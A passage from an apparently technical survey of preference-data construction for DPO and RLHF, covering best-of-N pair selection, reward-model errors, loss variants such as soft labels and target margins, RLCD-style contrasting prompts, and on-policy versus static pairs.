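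| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Using the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one lowers performance little or not at all, but using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one lowers it by 7 to 11 points.

Pairs with a small gap between the chosen and rejected answers gave the worst results. With a rejected answer at μ + 2σ, the model ended less than five points above its starting score of 23.8. This doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because choosing a higher-scoring rejected answer also makes DPO push down an answer that is better than nearly everything else the model writes.

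The paper attributes the failure of best-against-worst pairs to overfitting. These pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets compared, but produced a worse model than less extreme pairs did. The paper also argues theoretically that the gap between the extremes grows with √(2 log N), which saturates the sigmoid in the DPO loss and weakens the learning signal. However, this argument uses the reward model's scores instead of the DPO margin, which is what the loss depends on. The margin could saturate the sigmoid only later in training, if extreme pairs are easy to tell apart.

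In the 200-sample experiment, pairing the top answer with the lowest-scoring one instead of the one at μ − 2σ took the score from 48.1 to 43.1. The wider gap between the paired answers can't easily explain this drop. Among 200 normally distributed scores, the answer at μ − 2σ is about the fifth-lowest, and choosing the lowest instead widens the gap by only about 16%. The lowest-scoring answer is probably different in kind, perhaps garbled, cut short or off topic, and a pair with such an answer teaches the model to avoid something it hardly ever does.

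The paper recommends using the worst of five random answers as the rejected one and the best of all N as the chosen one. It presents the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although on a normal distribution the worst of five lies on average at μ − 1.16σ. The difference matters little, because when the chosen answer is the highest-scoring one, results hardly change as the rejected answer moves between μ − 2σ and μ. It is more important to avoid rejected answers from the extreme bottom of the score distribution.

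With the rejected answer chosen this way, scores rose as N grew from 5 to 200, except that one model's score dropped slightly after 100. But the gain was modest given how many more samples it took. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 49.1 with 400 samples and a rejected answer at μ − 2σ, compared with 48.2 for DPO with five samples, as reported in the paper that introduced SimPO, another preference-learning method. The raw win rate rose more, from 47.5 to 50.2.

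### How extreme scores select the reward model's errors

A reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers that were scored too high, and picking the lowest favours those scored too low. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of the score gap between the two picks is error.

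That share stays the same for every N, so the true gap still grows with more samples. Extra sampling does harm only if the errors are concentrated at the extremes. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a quirk, such as unusual formatting, that makes the reward model score it far below the rest regardless of quality. With five samples, an answer with the quirk scores lowest for 5% of prompts. With 200 samples, this rises to 87%, and most of the dataset then trains the model to avoid the quirk.

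The same can happen at the top, where reward models may overrate answers unlike those in their training data. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* attributes this to the narrow coverage of preference data. The results above suggest that errors at the top did less damage, at least with ArmoRM on chat prompts. A weaker reward model, or one that strongly favors longer answers, could reverse that.

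The highest-scoring answer in a large batch may also be bad in absolute terms. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) note that a reward model trained on pairs learns only which answer is better, so on hard prompts it can select the least bad of many unacceptable answers, and the risk grows with the number of samples. They add an "outside option" to the preference data so that the reward model can learn a threshold for acceptable answers. Their experiments concern answers served to users, but the same threshold could screen out prompts for which even the chosen answer isn't worth imitating. Including good answers in the pairs matters in DPO because, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* notes, the loss can't directly raise the probability of good answers that are missing from the pairs.

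Extreme selection has a cost even when the judge is perfect. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed what a reward model learns from such pairs. In their simplest version of best-against-worst, the rejected answer is the worst of a separate batch of N. When each individual answer is rare, their result simplifies to

learned reward = (N − 1) · log(F / (1 − F)) + constant,

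where F is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than this one. The learned reward ranks answers correctly, but its size depends on rank and N, and the true reward gap has no influence on it. Between answers at the 80th and 90th percentiles, the learned gap is 0.8 for N = 2 and 3.2 for N = 5. Larger batches therefore exaggerate the differences between answers, which makes each comparison easier to learn from.

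Datasets built from large batches also contain almost only top and bottom answers, so the learner has to extrapolate how middling answers compare. The best of five answers falls below the 90th percentile 59% of the time, whereas the best of 200 practically never does. Pukdee and colleagues recommend large batches when labels are scarce and small ones when generation is the bottleneck. They studied reward models, so the advice applies to DPO only by analogy.

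### Large gaps against small ones in image generation

The cleanest comparison of score gaps comes from image generation. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt with a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise, and scored them with a reward model. They then trained with DPO on the pair with the largest score gap, the pair with the smallest gap, or all six pairs.

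Training on the pairs with the largest gap gave the fastest learning and the best final result. Training on the pairs with the smallest gap improved the model slowly, and training on all pairs fell in between. The pairs always came from the same pool of images, so differences between generators can't explain the result. The paper's abstract says that small-gap pairs can degrade DPO, but in this experiment they only slowed learning.

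Chen and colleagues then replaced the pairs with a weight for each image, equal to its reward minus the prompt's average reward, divided by the standard deviation. They give an example of four images with rewards of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. If all six pairs count equally, the images receive net weights of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so training makes the second image more likely even though its reward is close to those of the last two. The standardised weights are 1.7, −0.5, −0.6 and −0.6. Training on all images with these weights worked better than training on the pairs with the largest reward gaps.

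For the stain answers, the method gives A a weight of 0.8, B 0.6 and C −1.4. It therefore treats B as a good answer, which plain DPO on the pair A–B would not do. But because the method divides by the standard deviation, the weights stay just as large when the answers hardly differ. If C had scored 1.1, the weights would have been 1.2, −1.2 and 0. On such prompts, the method enlarges the judge's errors along with the differences.

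### When close pairs are worth keeping

Close pairs carry finer distinctions. A model trained only on pairs that contrast good advice with bleach learns to avoid bleach, but learns nothing about the cold rinse. Once it no longer recommends bleach, it can learn little more from A–C, and the remaining improvements are all distinctions like the one between A and B.

Statistics supports part of this argument. When votes are used to estimate the size of a reward gap, the information in one vote is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the vote goes to the better answer. That is 0.25 for A–B and 0.10 for A–C, so another vote against the bleach answer adds less than another vote on A–B. But a single vote on A–B is still nearly a coin toss, so the advantage appears only with many votes, or many pairs that teach the same distinction.

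Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, deliberately include close pairs. For each of 450 maths problems, a model wrote eight solutions, each with a different strategy, and a language model scored each solution between 0 and 1. The first phase of training pairs the best solution with each of the other seven, with an average score gap of 0.35. The second phase stays within one strategy and mostly pairs a solution with the model's own corrected version, so the two share a plan and differ mainly in the correction.

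On the DeepMath benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model solved 64.2% of problems before training, 66.1% after the first phase and 69.8% after the second. The second-phase gain is better evidence for training on solutions that share a plan than for training on pairs with small gaps. The paper says that it prioritises pairs with gaps under 0.15, but these make up only 25% of the second phase, while 45% have gaps of at least 0.30. The sampling scheme raised the average gap to 0.244, from 0.15–0.20 under uniform sampling.

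Another of their results fits the idea that fine distinctions need plenty of data. With a quarter of the second-phase pairs, ordinary DPO with binary labels did slightly better than their method on held-out comparisons (46.8% against 45.6%). Their method was ahead with half the pairs, and with all of them it scored 58.9% against 56.4%. The other two models they tested showed the same crossover.

Their two phases form a curriculum from clear to close pairs. Li and colleagues used a similar curriculum to keep most of DPO's gain despite reversed labels. As the gap between the paired answers narrows, one curriculum also changes the kind of comparison, and the other changes the difficulty of the prompts. DPO runs also usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so the close pairs, which come last, get smaller updates. Some of the benefit of a curriculum may simply come from giving these pairs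 less weight.

Other research that seems to favour close pairs selects them by DPO margin, so the paired answers may still be far apart in quality. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) picks pairs with small DPO margins and reports better results than selecting pairs with large ones. Huang and colleagues score each pair by its reward gap minus the size of the model's own implicit gap. They compute the implicit gap from each answer's average log-probability per token so that it isn't zero before training. Pair A–B ranks low on this score from the start because its small reward gap leaves little to learn.

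Whether close pairs are worth keeping generally depends on how reliable their labels are. A unit test that shows one program failing is just as trustworthy when the two programs differ by a single character, but a reward model is less trustworthy when it compares two similar pieces of advice. When the judge is weak, closeness is useful mainly for choosing among pairs that already have a clear winner, which is how DCRM selection uses it.

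### Changing the loss instead of the data

Selection either keeps a pair or drops it. A different loss can keep every pair but change how strongly each one affects training and when that effect stops. The table compares several options, using the reward gaps of 0.2 and 2.0 from the stain example. Plain DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50 at the start of training.

| Loss | Starting weight, A–B | Starting weight, A–C | Margin at which A–B stops pulling |
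|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO, any beta | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |
| Fixed target margin of 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | never |
| Target margin equal to the reward gap | 0.55 | 0.88 | never |
| Soft label, 10% doubt for every pair | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| Soft label set by the reward gap | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.2 |

Beta helps A–B the least. It multiplies every pair's gradient by the same number, and Adam largely cancels that scaling. Beta also affects how far the model moves, but it does so for strong and weak pairs alike, so it doesn't help identify which pairs are reliable.

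A target margin γ changes the loss to −log σ(DPO margin − γ), so a pair keeps a high weight until its margin passes γ. SimPO, one of two methods that introduced this idea in 2024, uses the same target for every pair. It also replaces DPO's implicit rewards with beta times the average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference model. A fixed target requires the same margin for a near-tie as for a clear win, so it adds no information.

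Offset DPO, the other method, makes the target grow with the reward gap, which adds information that DPO normally discards. A–C starts with only 1.6 times the weight of A–B, and this ratio grows to 2.4 once both margins reach 1. But with a fixed label, A–B never stops contributing to the gradient.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets each pair's target during training. Pairs with a larger margin in the current model get a higher target, and a penalty keeps the targets from drifting too far apart. When added to DPO, the method starts with all margins at zero, so A–B and A–C get the same target. A–B's margin then grows more slowly, so its target and weight drop.

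This method uses no new information from a judge, only what the model has learned from the other pairs. That helps when a pair is mislabelled, because the model will tend to disagree with the wrong label. But the method also gives less weight to correct labels that contradict the model's habits, and Huang and colleagues' score ranks those pairs first. Which method is better depends on whether the model disagrees with a label more often because the label is wrong or because the model hasn't yet learned what it teaches.

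Sun and colleagues compared several such additions to DPO, using pairs made from the best and worst of five of the model's own answers. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 46.8 | 22.5 | 67.8 | 32.3 |
| Soft labels, same doubt for every pair | 47.8 | 23.7 | 68.2 | 34.1 |
| Beta adjusted during training | 48.2 | 23.3 | 68.0 | 32.4 |
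| Dynamic target margins | 47.8 | 23.8 | 70.6 | 34.4 |

Every variant beat plain DPO, but most gains were no larger than the standard errors of about 1.2 to 1.5 points. Dynamic targets clearly led the other additions only on Gemma. The gains with SimPO were larger on some benchmarks.

Sun and colleagues also reversed some labels at random to test robustness, using SimPO on Mistral-7B. Averaged over the benchmarks, dynamic targets improved on plain SimPO by 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% reversed and 1.6 with 20% reversed. Adding noise did not increase the gain, so resistance to wrong labels may not be the main reason the method works. In their theory, they describe the method as soft labelling that adapts to each pair. This relies on an approximation that holds only when the change in the target is much smaller than the margin, so it fails for the pairs the method is meant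 to protect, whose margins are near zero.

Uncertainty penalties use outside information, such as how much several reward models disagree about an answer. Houliston and colleagues first consider a version that adds the chosen answer's uncertainty to the DPO margin and subtracts the rejected answer's. For A–B, this has almost no effect, because two nearly identical answers should be about equally uncertain, so the two terms nearly cancel.

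Their preferred version avoids the cancellation by multiplying each answer's implicit reward by a factor that grows with its uncertainty. If the factor is 1.3 for both A and B, the pair's weight falls sooner, but its gradient starts 1.3 times as large as in plain DPO and becomes smaller only after the ordinary DPO margin passes about 1.1. For much of training, the method can therefore increase an uncertain pair's influence instead of reducing it. It improved on DPO in tests with GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model. For close pairs, the uncertainty of the comparison itself would be a better quantity to use, since reward models can disagree about how good A and B are and still all prefer A.

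Soft labels treat each label as probably right, not certainly right. If ε is the chance that the label is wrong, the loss is (1 − ε) times the DPO loss for the given label plus ε times the DPO loss for the reverse. With the same ε for every pair, A–B and A–C keep equal weights. The loss now has a minimum, but with ε = 0.1 it is at a margin of 2.2 for both pairs, which is far too high for A–B.

Setting ε from the reward gap gives 45% doubt for A–B and 12% for A–C. Each step then equals the average step over many human voters, without the scatter of single votes. The margins settle at the reward gaps, 0.2 and 2.0. The model still learns little from A–B, because the pair's starting weight is a tenth of the usual one, but what it learns is no longer mostly noise.

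All of this depends on the judge's scores being on the right scale. ArmoRM's typical gap of 0.03 between two answers would imply a 49% chance that the judge preferred the worse one, which would leave almost no training signal. The scores therefore first need rescaling until the probabilities they imply match how often people, or a more trusted judge, agree with the judge's preferences. Rescaling doesn't remove a constant bias in the judge, such as a preference for short answers.

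## Using contrasting prompts to separate the two answers

A soft label limits the harm from a pair like A–B, but it doesn't make the two answers less alike. Using different prompts can. If a model answers a question once when instructed to be helpful and once when instructed to be unhelpful, the answers should differ in helpfulness, and the instructions already indicate which one is better.

### How RLCD builds and labels a pair

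Yang and colleagues turned this idea into RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation). They compared it mainly with RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which a model answers the same prompt twice and a language model judges the answers. RLCD has five steps:

1. Make two copies of the conversation. Where the assistant's turn begins, add "(giving a helpful response)" to one copy and "(giving an unhelpful response)" to the other.
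2. Sample one answer from each copy.
3. Label the answer to the positive prompt as chosen. No judge reads either answer.
4. Fine-tune a preference model on the pairs, so that it learns to score answers.
5. Use the scores as rewards in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

RLCD therefore trains a reward model first, which DPO doesn't need. DPO could use the pairs from step 3 directly, but Yang and colleagues left that for later work. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (2024) names RLCD's separate reward model as a main difference from its own approach.

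The two prompts should be as similar as possible except in the quality they ask for, where they should differ as much as possible. For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of descriptions, such as "(ethical response)" and "(unethical response)", and drew one pair at random each time. They also gave the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description to widen the contrast. In one example, where a user wants help insulting somebody, the positive prompt produced a warning about the consequences and the negative prompt produced encouragement.

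The descriptions can also target a narrow difference. For the stain question, "(complete instructions)" and "(instructions that skip a step)" might produce answers much like A and B. If the model followed the descriptions reliably, the label would be far more accurate than a single vote, which is right 55% of the time.

### Results with a weak judge and a stronger one

The RLCD experiments date from 2023 and used base models that are now old. They always trained LLaMA-7B, using pairs generated by either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. For each comparison, people rated 200 pairs of outputs. The two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The last column gives the share of training labels that agreed with a separate reward model trained on human choices.

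| Source of pairs | Task | Human score, RLCD–RLAIF | GPT-4 preferred RLCD | Label accuracy, RLCD / RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Harmlessness | 5.62–3.38 | 84.8% | 0.54 / 0.44 |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness | 5.88–3.12 | 85.4% | 0.68 / 0.56 |
| LLaMA-7B | Story outlines | 5.97–3.03 | 78.5% | – |
| LLaMA-30B | Harmlessness | 4.71–4.29 | 60.3% | 0.60 / 0.46 |
| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness | 4.51–4.49 | 47.8% | 0.74 / 0.66 |
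| LLaMA-30B | Story outlines | 4.76–4.24 | 35.9% | – |

RLCD easily beat RLAIF with LLaMA-7B, but their human scores were nearly equal with LLaMA-30B. The larger model both wrote and judged RLAIF's answers, so we can't tell from these results alone whether better writing or better judging narrowed the gap.

Another experiment kept RLCD's pairs but replaced their labels with the language model's own verdicts. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the original labels 86.0% of the time on harmlessness and 86.3% on helpfulness. The relabelled pairs did about as badly against RLCD as ordinary RLAIF pairs had, even though they came from contrasting prompts. LLaMA-7B could write a better and a worse answer but couldn't reliably tell them apart. The original labels had much less advantage with LLaMA-30B, which is a stronger judge. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on them only 54.6%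 of the time on harmlessness and 47.3% on helpfulness, and preferred the relabelled version on story outlines.

Yang and colleagues also sampled both answers from the positive prompt and let LLaMA-7B judge them. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD to this version 81.2% of the time on harmlessness and 89.9% on helpfulness, so the positive description wasn't enough by itself. They attribute RLCD's advantage to the contrast between the prompts. But this version also used the weak judge's labels, and the relabelling experiment suggests that those labels account for much of the loss. The contrast may have helped mainly by making a judge unnecessary.

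The negative answers didn't always add much either. In human ratings with LLaMA-7B, supervised fine-tuning on the positive answers alone scored about the same as RLCD on harmlessness (4.49 against 4.51), though much lower on helpfulness (3.27 against 5.73).

### Clearer pairs in return for better labels

Yang and colleagues describe RLCD as trading away some pairs near the decision boundary, where the two answers are almost equally good, for labels that are more accurate on average. On helpfulness with LLaMA-7B, label accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.68. By the earlier arithmetic for noisy labels, this increase triples the average push towards the better answer.

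Their appendix analyses the trade-off with a simple model. Answer quality is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average set by the prompt. An RLAIF judge's score for each answer is the answer's quality plus an error that also has a standard deviation of 1. RLCD always picks the answer from the positive prompt, regardless of quality. The table assumes that RLCD's two prompts are three standard deviations apart and calls a pair close if its answers differ by at most 0.2. The appendix gives the accuracy of RLAIF's labels and both figures for close pairs in the last row, and the other figures follow from the same assumptions.

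| | RLAIF | RLCD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all pairs | 75% | 98% |
| Share of pairs that are close | 11% | 1.2% |
| Correct labels, close pairs | 52.8% | 57.4% |

RLCD's labels are more accurate even on close pairs, because the slightly better answer is more likely to have come from the positive prompt. But close pairs become about nine times rarer, so the reward model trains on few pairs that differ only slightly.

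In this model, RLCD labels close pairs more accurately than the judge does once the prompts are more than about 1.1 standard deviations apart. Halving the judge's error doubles that threshold and raises the judge's overall accuracy from 75% to 85%, while keeping the close pairs.

The prompts in the experiments were probably much less than three standard deviations apart. Taken at face value, RLCD's label accuracies of 0.54 to 0.74 imply a distance of 0.1 to 0.9 standard deviations. The true distance may be larger because the separate reward model also makes mistakes, but the experiments don't confirm the advantage on close pairs.

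With LLaMA-30B, RLCD's labels for helpfulness were still more accurate than RLAIF's (0.74 against 0.66), but the models trained with the two methods tied. The RLCD model may have learned less from its clearer pairs. Yang and colleagues used the same prompts for both model sizes and suggest that a larger model might do better with less contrast between the prompts.

### What else the prompts change

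Labels by construction reward everything that separates the two prompts' answers, whether or not it matters for quality. Suppose a preference model has unlimited pairs for one question. For two unlabelled answers a and b, the most it can learn is the probability that a came from the positive prompt and b from the negative one. By Bayes' rule, this is σ(s(a) − s(b)), with

s(y) = log π(y | positive prompt) − log π(y | negative prompt).

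This is the Bradley-Terry formula with s in place of the reward. An answer gets a high reward when it is more likely under the positive prompt, even if that is due only to its opening words.

Training can then exaggerate the cue. If the odds of opening with "Sorry" are 1.5 times as high under the positive prompt as under the negative one, the exact solution given earlier for RLHF and DPO raises that factor to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the odds of that opening grow by a factor of about 58 if nothing else in the answer depends on it. Real training stops well short of this, but it also raises the odds.

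In early experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model soon learned to begin most answers with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many mentions of politeness from the prompt descriptions. When the descriptions covered only harmlessness, the trained model often gave irrelevant but harmless replies. In the main helpfulness experiment with LLaMA-7B, RLCD's answers averaged 118 tokens and RLAIF's 35. Some of that length was useful detail, but length itself may also have swayed the human and GPT-4 judgements in RLCD's favour.

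*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) argues that irrelevant differences within a pair obscure the useful ones, which is also the idea behind DCRM. Near-identical prompts reduce irrelevant differences but don't eliminate them, because changing one word in a prompt can change the tone, length and format of an answer.

The label can also be wrong. A model may not follow the description, or it may happen to write a good answer to the negative prompt. In RLCD's data, 26% to 46% of the labels conflicted with the separate reward model's scores.

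Answers generated with contrasting prompts are no longer samples from the model's ordinary behaviour. Between two ordinary samples, stylistic differences unrelated to the judge's preference average out over many pairs. With contrasting prompts, the first DPO update follows the average score vector of the positive answers minus that of the negative ones, so any consistent difference in style adds up across the dataset. The negative answers may also show faults that the model almost never shows without the prompt, much like the worst of 200 samples.

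### Checking the labels with the same two prompts

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, used RLCD's prompts with DPO. Their method, DLMA, generates a pair as RLCD does, then computes the log-probability of both answers under both prompts and scores the pair as s(chosen) − s(rejected). An ideal preference model would learn the same s from such pairs, but here the language model computes it directly.

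The target margin in the DPO loss is 0.2 times the score, which is limited to between −40 and 40. A pair with a score of 30 has a target of 6 and starts with a weight of almost 1, while a pair with a score of −5 has a target of −1 and starts with a weight of 0.27. DLMA keeps the label on a pair with a negative score, but the pair has less influence.

With Llama-2-7B and a dataset of safety questions, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare full DLMA with versions that lacked one part.

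| DLMA compared with | DLMA wins | DLMA loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers from the same prompt | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| PPO instead of DPO | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| No score in the loss | 30% | 17% | 53% |

Contrasting prompts made the largest difference here, and this time the final stage was DPO. DLMA also beat the original Llama-2-7B when the original was given the positive prompt, by 47% to 18%. This is possible because training shifts the model in the direction of the difference between the two prompts, and can shift it further than the positive prompt does.

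On pairs from contrasting prompts, the score matched human choices 79.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% when Llama-2-7B had to name the better answer. On text from other sources, the score matched human labels 51.0% of the time, which is near chance.

Even on the model's own pairs, the positive answer is less likely to be the better one when the score is low. GPT-4 preferred the positive answer in only 35% of safety pairs with scores from 0 to 10, but in 80% of those above 30. Some of the remaining pairs may be ties. The score is better at detecting answers that went against their prompt than at detecting a bad cue in the prompt itself. For example, if the positive prompt encourages "Sorry", an answer that begins with "Sorry" gets a higher score.

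*Is Free Self-Alignment Possible?* (2024) has the model write its own contrasting prompts. For each question, a base model describes a helpful agent and a harmful one, then answers as each of them. Some answers don't match the description because a base model has no instruction training, so the method filters the answers.

### Combining prompted and ordinary answers

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on clear pairs first and close ones last. It starts with contrastive pairs, built as in RLCD. It then uses bridging pairs, in which one answer comes from the ordinary prompt and the other from either the positive or the negative prompt. It ends with random pairs, in which both answers come from the ordinary prompt. Only the random pairs, a quarter of the data, need a judge. As in RLCD, the reward model is then used for PPO.

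LLaMA-3.3-70B, a far stronger judge than those in the RLCD experiments, labelled the random pairs. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained LLaMA-3-8B to the untrained one. Careful labelling means the judge reasoned before choosing and saw the answers in both orders.

| Pairs for the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, simpler labelling | 83% | 87% | 79% |
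| Contrastive (RLCD) | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Random, careful labelling | 88% | 90% | 85% |
| Contrastive, then bridging, then random | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| The same stages in shuffled order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| The same stages in reverse order | 80% | 82% | 81% |

Contrastive pairs did better than random pairs with simpler labels but worse than random pairs with careful labels. Across three models and three tasks, RLCD did worse than careful labelling in seven of nine comparisons, tied in one and did better in one. Most differences were only one to four percentage points, but they support the earlier finding that contrasting prompts lose their advantage when the labels on ordinary pairs are good.

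The full curriculum did best in all nine comparisons. Every order used the same kinds of pairs, so the gain depended on order as well as on variety. One explanation is that a reward model learns close comparisons more easily after clear ones. Another is that the last stage has the most influence. The reverse order ends with contrastive pairs, whose answers are least like those the reward model has to score in PPO. Lin and colleagues did not test an order that mixes all the pairs evenly throughout, which would help separate these explanations.

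Larger models also follow the prompts more reliably. GPT-4o judged the assumed order of bridging pairs to be wrong in 11–15% of cases for Gemma-2B, 4–9% for LLaMA-3-8B and 1–3% for Qwen2.5-32B. These error rates are much lower than those in RLCD's data, even though bridging pairs have only half the contrast. However, RLCD used different models and a different judge. Scale therefore improves both labels assigned by construction and labels assigned by a judge, and the better choice for a given task depends on which improves faster.

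### Prompting one side, and using prompts only to score

Sometimes only one answer needs a special prompt. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training in which a system prompt leads the fine-tuned model to refuse, and the refusal becomes the chosen answer. The developers had also tried pairing human-written refusals with the model's own responses, but the model assigned the human-written text very low probability. Training on it caused too many refusals and made the model lose other abilities. Using the model's own refusals avoided both problems. Although a prompted answer is not the model's ordinary behaviour, it can be much closer to it than text from elsewhere.

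Other recent methods use contrasting prompts only to score the model's answers. *RLCSD* (2026) does this for problems with checkable answers. The model solves a problem without help, then computes the probability of each token in its solution under two hints, one correct solution and one wrong one. Training reinforces tokens that are more likely with the correct hint than with the wrong one. The score is the log-ratio s, computed for each token of an ordinary sample. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a similar contrast. It gives a 4-billion-parameter model correct and wrong hints in the same format and combines the difference with an 8-billion-parameter model to form a teacher.

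However, a single wrong hint can give a misleading signal. When the model's solution is wrong in a different way from the hint, its tokens may fit the wrong hint less well than the correct one, in which case the method encourages a wrong solution. *RLCSD* reports that this happened with a substantial share of wrong solutions, whereas the signal for correct solutions was positive 98.9% of the time. Finding a hint with a matching mistake would require an expensive judge, so the method averages over several wrong hints instead.

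*Can We Trust the Teacher?* (2026) shows algebraically that the subtraction cancels preferences that both hints produce equally, such as one for short steps, but keeps preferences that differ between the hints, along with any difference in their errors. Hints in the same format can therefore still pass on a difference in style.

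## Taking one or both answers from another model

A contrasting prompt can only bring out answers the model can already write. Another model can supply a better stain remedy than A, or a mistake the trained model would never make. The other model can write the chosen answer, the rejected answer or both. Each option needs its own evidence, because the two answers in a pair contribute differently to what the trained model learns.

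### When a model's own pairs train it better

The basic argument for same-policy pairs is that they cover what the model actually writes. Kim and colleagues show, for a simplified setting in which training on one answer leaves all others alone, that the DPO loss provides no gradient for answers that appear in no pair. If a model habitually recommends bleach and the pairs only compare other models' advice about soap and vinegar, nothing in the loss corrects the habit directly. However, same-policy pairs won't include an excellent answer that the model hardly ever samples.

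Early work favoured the model's own answers. Tajwar and colleagues made the case in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), and in the same year Tang and colleagues linked DPO's weaker results to the lack of fresh samples from the model. Huang and Goyal's comparison of sources mostly agreed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* complicates this picture. It compares a model's own pairs with static pairs, whose answers come from the UltraFeedback dataset and so from other models. PairRM labelled both kinds, so the judge was always the same. Three models trained for two rounds each, with these length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates:

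| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Static | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Static, then static | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Static, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then static | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained 9.45 points from its own pairs and 3.14 from static ones. Zephyr, which had completed only supervised fine-tuning, gained 5.58 from its own pairs and 12.65 from static ones. After a round on static pairs, Zephyr gained 12.51 points from its own pairs and 3.00 from more static ones. Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, got worse when it trained on its own pairs first.

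The researchers explain this with two stages of training. A model needs varied examples until it can write good answers, and then it benefits more from high-quality ones. To test this, they sampled a third set of pairs entirely from Llama-3, which were better than the static pairs but less varied. Zephyr gained only 5.4 points from them in the first round. After a static round it gained 8.6, compared with 12.5 from its own pairs. Llama-3 was somewhat stronger than Zephyr at that point, so this last comparison suggests that a model's own answers have an advantage beyond their quality. Without the length correction, however, the two sets of pairs led to almost the same win rate (37.0 and 36.9).

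A simple test can pick the source before any training. For each prompt, a judge compares the model's two answers with the two static answers, which makes four comparisons. If the model's answers win more than half of all comparisons, it should train on its own pairs. Llama-3 won 62%, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. (The printed formula gives the static answers' share, but the scores make sense only as the model's own share.)

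Including two more models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, the test picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs, when it won 58% of the comparisons but gained more from static pairs. Some of the successes mean little because Pythia scored below 3% throughout and the sources differed by less than a point. The test can also be badly wrong with a loss other than DPO. With SLiC-HF, Llama-3 fell from 28.9 to 12.7 when it switched from static pairs to its own, the source the test had picked.

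### How the choice of pairs affects convergence

The coverage argument doesn't imply that two ordinary samples from the current model make the best pair. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) analyses how quickly DPO converges under different sampling rules. Its theory assumes that every answer has its own adjustable score, all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each step uses the exact average gradient. It defines the error for a pair as the reward gap minus the DPO margin.

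If training draws both answers uniformly from all possible answers, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, in which each step removes a roughly constant share of the error. With a mixed sampler, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is quadratic convergence. After five steps, the two bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002.

The improvement comes from the shape of the sigmoid. The push from a pair is proportional to σ(reward gap) − σ(DPO margin). When the reward gap is large, the sigmoid is flatter there, so the same error produces a weaker correction. Near the solution, the ideal sampler compensates by giving each pair a weight of

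2 + e^z + e^(−z),

where z is the reward gap. This is 1 divided by the slope of the sigmoid. The weight is 4.0 for A–B and 9.5 for A–C, so A–C should appear about 2.4 times as often. Close pairs remain useful in this theory, but they shouldn't dominate. Since the true rewards are unknown, the practical method uses the DPO margin as an estimate of z.

For language models, Shi and colleagues combine ordinary same-policy pairs with pairs drawn from two altered versions of the model. One version is further from the reference model than the current model is, and the other is halfway between the current model and the reference. Combining the logits of the current model and the reference approximates both versions, so no outside model is necessary.

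They classify ordinary same-policy sampling as a form of the slower uniform rule, but it still worked well in practice. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, training for three rounds with pairs from the frozen reference model gave a win rate of 73.3% against that model. Pairs from the current model gave 78.3%, and the new sampler gave 80.7%. On a second dataset, the figures were 79.0%, 83.5% and 84.4%, and the difference between the last two is within the variation between runs. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so an independent judge might find smaller gains.

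The separation is much larger in theory than in the experiments. One reason may be that language models share parameters between answers, so an update to one answer changes many others. Shi and colleagues list as a limitation that their theory gives each answer a separate score.

### A stronger model as the source of chosen answers

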